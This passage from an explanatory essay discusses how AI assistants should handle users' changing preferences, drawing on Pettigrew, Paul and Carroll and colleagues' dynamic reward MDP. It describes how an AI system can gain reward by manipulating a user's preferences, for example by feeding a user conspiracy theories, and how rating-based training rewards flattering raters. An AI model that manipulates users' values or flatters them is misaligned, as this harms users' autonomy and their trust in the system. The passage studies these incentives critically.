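|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Aneri should join the police if her present self gets less than 5/7 (about 71 percent) of the weight, and otherwise take the conservation job.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) summarises how a person should weight the values of her past, present and future selves. A person owes some weight to every self, unless she finds that self's values morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from, or to a future self whom the decision affects most. Beyond that, she may favour the selves in whom she recognises herself, or spread the weight evenly.

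An assistant would struggle to apply this. The values of different selves have to be on the same scale, just as scores for travel and heating do. If Aneri's future 10 were only a 5 on her present scale, the police job could never score highest. The assistant also needs Ines's own weights. Pettigrew suggests looking for them in what people say, what they have chosen before and what others like them do, but he concedes that many people have never set any.

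### Experiences that nobody can assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a more basic difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they value. Paul argues that a person can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like for her, so she has no value to put in the table. Moving permanently into her son's house might be such an experience for Ines.

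A leading reply, which Pettigrew's framework supports, is to treat the unknown value as one more uncertainty. Suppose Ines values her present life at 6. The assistant estimates from the reports of similar people that she has a 70 percent chance of coming to value life with her son at 9 and a 30 percent chance of coming to value it at 2. The expected value to her future self is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, which can go into the weighted average.

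Paul objects that a person who decides this kind of question from statistics about other people is not choosing authentically, because she sets aside her own view of her life. I find this a better reason to leave the decision to Ines than to make no estimate. But the estimate is also weak because the people who report being happy have already changed and, like Deborah, might have been glad of whatever they ended up with. Their reports help predict whether Ines would be satisfied, but not whether the change would be good for her.

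### When the chooser can change the person

So far the person herself has been the decision-maker. If an assistant decides for Ines and can influence her values, it could make its choices look right by changing those values. Governments face a similar problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any of the options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would consider themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later objected that a nudge can pass this test simply by changing people's values.

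A nudge passes Pettigrew's revised test if the weighted average of a person's values favours it both before and after the nudge. In his example, someone without children values life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. If his present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, so Pettigrew accepts a nudge towards adoption. In a second version, the person currently values parenthood at 128 and life without children at 120. Adopting would lower these values to 12 and 8, but if he didn't adopt, they would stay the same. Parenthood then scores 99 and life without children 120, so the nudge fails, even though he would prefer parenthood both before and after adopting.

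The second verdict seems right, but the first is troubling. Any influence that raised his later enthusiasm for parenthood above 24 would pass, even though he doesn't want it now. A persuasive system might produce that enthusiasm more easily than it could serve the wishes he already has.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem formally. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It consists of possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, makes three changes:

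- It adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can be good in one state and bad in another.
- An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world.

In the simplest example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob rates seeing the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. The original Bob would want the system to do nothing, while the influenced Bob would want it to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no course of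 action is best under every reward function Bob could come to have.

They compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more reason to influence her |
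| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can lock in old preferences, and may still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her improve further, and some influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
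| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | A single self can veto any action |

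A system that optimizes initial reward can, surprisingly, have a reason to influence a person's later preferences even though it ignores them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he hates it. By his original preferences, the assistant should keep encouraging him, even though he now rates each further step at −10.

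Myopic reward fails in cases like clickbait, which pleases a reader at first but later makes her trust the recommendations less. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait, but it could also manipulate her more slowly, so no single planning horizon removes both problems.

ParetoUD comes closest to a guarantee. Its name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", which means that no possible self is worse off than if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. Applying it to Ines would also require defining inaction, because her assistant has booked her travel for five years and stopping now would change her life.

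Carroll and colleagues did not include Pettigrew's average in their comparison, but it doesn't avoid the problem either. Over ten steps, the original Bob rates constant influence at −1,000 and the influenced Bob rates it at +1,000. If each step's self gets equal weight, the influenced Bob has nine tenths of the weight, so the system should go ahead. Bob could give no weight to selves he finds abhorrent, but the mathematics can't determine which selves those are. If the system instead made Bob practise the piano, which he hated until he could play, the numbers would be the same, but many people would approve of the influence.

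The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The problem is still practical, because current methods resemble some of the flawed objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward, so flattering the raters can raise the chatbot's reward.

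### Later proposals

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, so designers should limit how. A system may try to improve a person's well-being only within certain limits, two of which the paper formalises as follows:

- Inner coherence limits the total conflict, over time, between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
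- Reflective endorsement limits how much she would object to the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

These limits could rule out an app that keeps someone scrolling when she wants to sleep, but each has a loophole when used alone. A system could increase coherence by weakening Ines's wish for independence until it no longer conflicts with her wish for comfort. Reflective endorsement, like final reward, relies on her final preferences, so a system could satisfy it by changing her into someone who approves. The proposal also calls for bounds on manipulation, and it would rely heavily on them to close these loopholes. So far, the proposal is a mathematical sketch with no experimental test.

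*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population rather than one person, and describes values shifting through cultural drift, generational change or sudden changes in conditions. It points out that personalised assistants target the preferences they currently infer, and so do not allow for later changes in the user or in society.

Drawing on their kidney experiments, Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow "legitimate" changes in moral judgment and ignore arbitrary ones. The two are hard to separate in their own data. If the participants who came to rely on fewer features had worked out what mattered, a system should follow their later answers, but if they were only tired, it should follow the earlier ones. Tzeng and Dignum add a third possibility, that a person compromises for a while and then returns to the same values.

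### Ways to update a profile

Each method of updating a profile relies on an assumption about why the person's choices changed. Giving recent choices more weight makes sense if her values have really changed and her present values are the right target. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to language models. It multiplies the influence of each choice by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every time step since the choice was made.

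If γ is 0.9 and each of Ines's 48 journeys is one step, her latest journey has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. Her eight lifts are 17 percent of the journeys but get 57 percent of the total weight, so the assistant would start to favour lifts. If she accepted them only because her son sulked, the method would quickly record the effect of his pressure as her own preference. It would also make the profile noisier, because with this γ the weights never add up to more than 10, however many journeys she makes.

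Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated drift, for instance by switching the automatic judge of answers partway through the data. The method clearly beat those that ignore time, and it did as well as the usual method when preferences stayed the same. These results show that it can track changes in preferences, but the simulations did not test whether a given change should be followed.

Noise-robust learning makes nearly the opposite assumption. A simple version models a person as giving the wrong answer at some fixed rate, say 10 percent, so one surprising choice barely affects the estimated weights. This is appropriate when the choice was a slip, but if Ines has really changed her mind, the method treats her new choices as errors and keeps her old profile.

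A method that ignores the order of the choices also discards evidence. If her eight lifts were scattered at random among the 48 journeys, the chance of their being the eight most recent would be about 1 in 377 million. Random slips are therefore a poor explanation, although a run of bad weather could still be responsible. Growth, pressure and the assistant's influence would all produce the same sequence, so the order can't be used to distinguish between them.

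The assistant can also repeat its questions every few months. This assumes that asking doesn't affect the answers, which is doubtful if people partly construct their preferences in response to questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving people whose preferences are still forming more cases until their answers settle, but answers can also settle because people are tired. Repeating questions also doesn't reliably undo earlier influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, a system that retrains on his latest preferences will learn that he wants more conspiracy theories.

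The assistant has to vary its own behaviour to find out whether it is influencing Ines. It could list the train first on half of her trips, chosen at random. If she mostly takes whichever option comes first, the order is affecting her choices. Pettigrew cites a study by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people tended to choose what they encountered first. He notes that the effect appeared when they had no strong prior preference, so a large effect would also suggest that Ines doesn't much mind how she travels. The experiment would miss slower influence, such as the effect of two years of reminders about the risk of falling.

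Asking for reasons is the most direct way to tell whether a person's values changed through growth or pressure. Ines might say that she has come to enjoy the conversation in the car, or that her son is hurt when she refuses. This works only if she knows her reasons and feels free to give them. She may not know that the order of the list affects her, and she may not mention her son's sulking if he is in the room. The assistant should ask her in private and check her explanation against a new case, such as whether she is less keen on a lift from a silent neighbour if she says she likes the conversation.

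Finally, the assistant can show Ines her own inconsistencies. Keswani and colleagues suggest this for people who weigh many features afresh in each case, as an alternative to following their current preferences. It works if one of the choices was a mistake she would want to correct. But if she was compromising for a while, or if the two situations differ in a way the assistant has missed, both choices may be right, and pointing out the conflict puts pressure on her to give one up. The wording also matters, because "You used to value your independence" favours the old choice, whereas showing both choices with their dates and asking whether anything has changed leaves her free to defend either.

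### What the profile has to record

None of these methods works on a profile that contains only the sentence "Ines values her independence". Each entry needs further information:

| Information | Example for Ines | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Date | First noted five years ago, last confirmed two years ago | Weighting recent evidence and finding when a change began |
| Context | Trips to her sister, before the hip fracture | Separating a new value from a new situation |
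| Source | The assistant's inference from 40 bookings, with the options in the order she saw them | Discounting evidence that the assistant or her son helped to produce |
| Confidence | High that she preferred the train, low about why | Deciding when to ask her |
| Power to revise | Only Ines can change the entry, and the assistant keeps earlier versions | Correcting mistakes without losing the history |

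The profile should record confidence in what Ines chose separately from confidence in why she chose it, because the assistant can be nearly certain of her choice and have little idea which value explains it. The profile should also keep old entries instead of overwriting them, because Pettigrew's method gives weight to past selves and needs a record of what they valued.

The power to revise is the hardest part to specify, because people sometimes want to limit it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If her first request was an ordinary preference, the later one replaces it. If she meant it to protect her from making such requests later, obeying the later one defeats the first request's purpose.

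The profile should therefore record which kind of statement Ines made and, if she meant it to bind her, how she can cancel it. She might tell her assistant not to let her give up the train just because her son is upset, and agree that she can withdraw this instruction by repeating her request a day later, when he isn't there. The delay would let her cancel the instruction if she has really changed her mind, but not in response to one bad afternoon.
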